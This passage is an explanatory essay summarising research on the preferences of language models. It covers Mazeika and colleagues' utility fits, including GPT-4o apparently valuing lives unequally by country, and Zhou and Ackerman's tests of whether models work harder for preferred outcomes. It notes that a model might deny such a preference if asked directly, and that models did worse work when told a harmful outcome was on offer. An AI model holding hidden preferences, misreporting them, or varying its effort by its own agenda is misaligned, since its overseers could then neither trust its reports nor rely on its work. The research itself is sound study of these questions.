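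Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and the models had to choose one from each pair. The largest models rarely gave circular answers like those of the three shareholders who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Fewer than 1 percent of these models' sets of three outcomes were circular, compared with the quarter expected if they had chosen at random.

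Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a numerical value, or utility, to each outcome. They allowed for inconsistency by treating utility as varying around an average μ with a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average of 3 and a spread of 0.6, and y has an average of 2 and a spread of 0.8, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. Utilities of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

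Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have intended. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. They fitted utility curves of the form U = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b gives a ratio of ten to one. The model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

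Forced choices may exaggerate how definite these preferences are. A model might favour whichever option is labelled "A". Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always chose "A" would appear indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a more direct check. If both labels stand for the same outcome, the model should give each a probability of 50 percent. If it gives "A" 70 percent, the label is affecting the choice. The paper also measures how likely a model is to answer with one of the options, since it might have said something else if the choice were not forced.

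Researchers can misread even a system's consistent choices if those choices depend on what it expects to happen. In a hypothetical game, a system can give a partner $2, and the partner may give back $5 in the next round. A system that cares only about its own money will pay if it thinks the chance of repayment is above 40 percent, while a generous system may pay even if it expects nothing back. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the self-interested system expects no repayment will mistake it for a generous one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates how a system values outcomes from how it evaluates actions, which also depends on its planning and on what it assumes about its partner.

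Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that these preferences affect more than the answers to such questions. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. But choosing a painting in reply to a question is still a kind of stated preference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences about countries, religions, animals and policies. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. They told the model in the prompt that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high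 in some cases and low in others. Other AI models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

The researchers also changed the instructions in other ways, to check that the quality of the work could vary and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
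| "World-class" writer or translator against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models did better work when told that it was important, so they had room to improve, but they didn't do better work for an outcome they preferred. On the three levels at which a firm can take up a goal, these preferences were stated but not decisive.

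This doesn't prove that the models lacked the preferences. A professional translator might care which charity her client supports and still translate equally well for all of them. It is less plausible that the models ignored the prize because they took it to be fictional, since harmful outcomes did reduce the quality of their work. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so training may have given that aversion more influence over the models' behavior than the preferences they reveal in forced choices.
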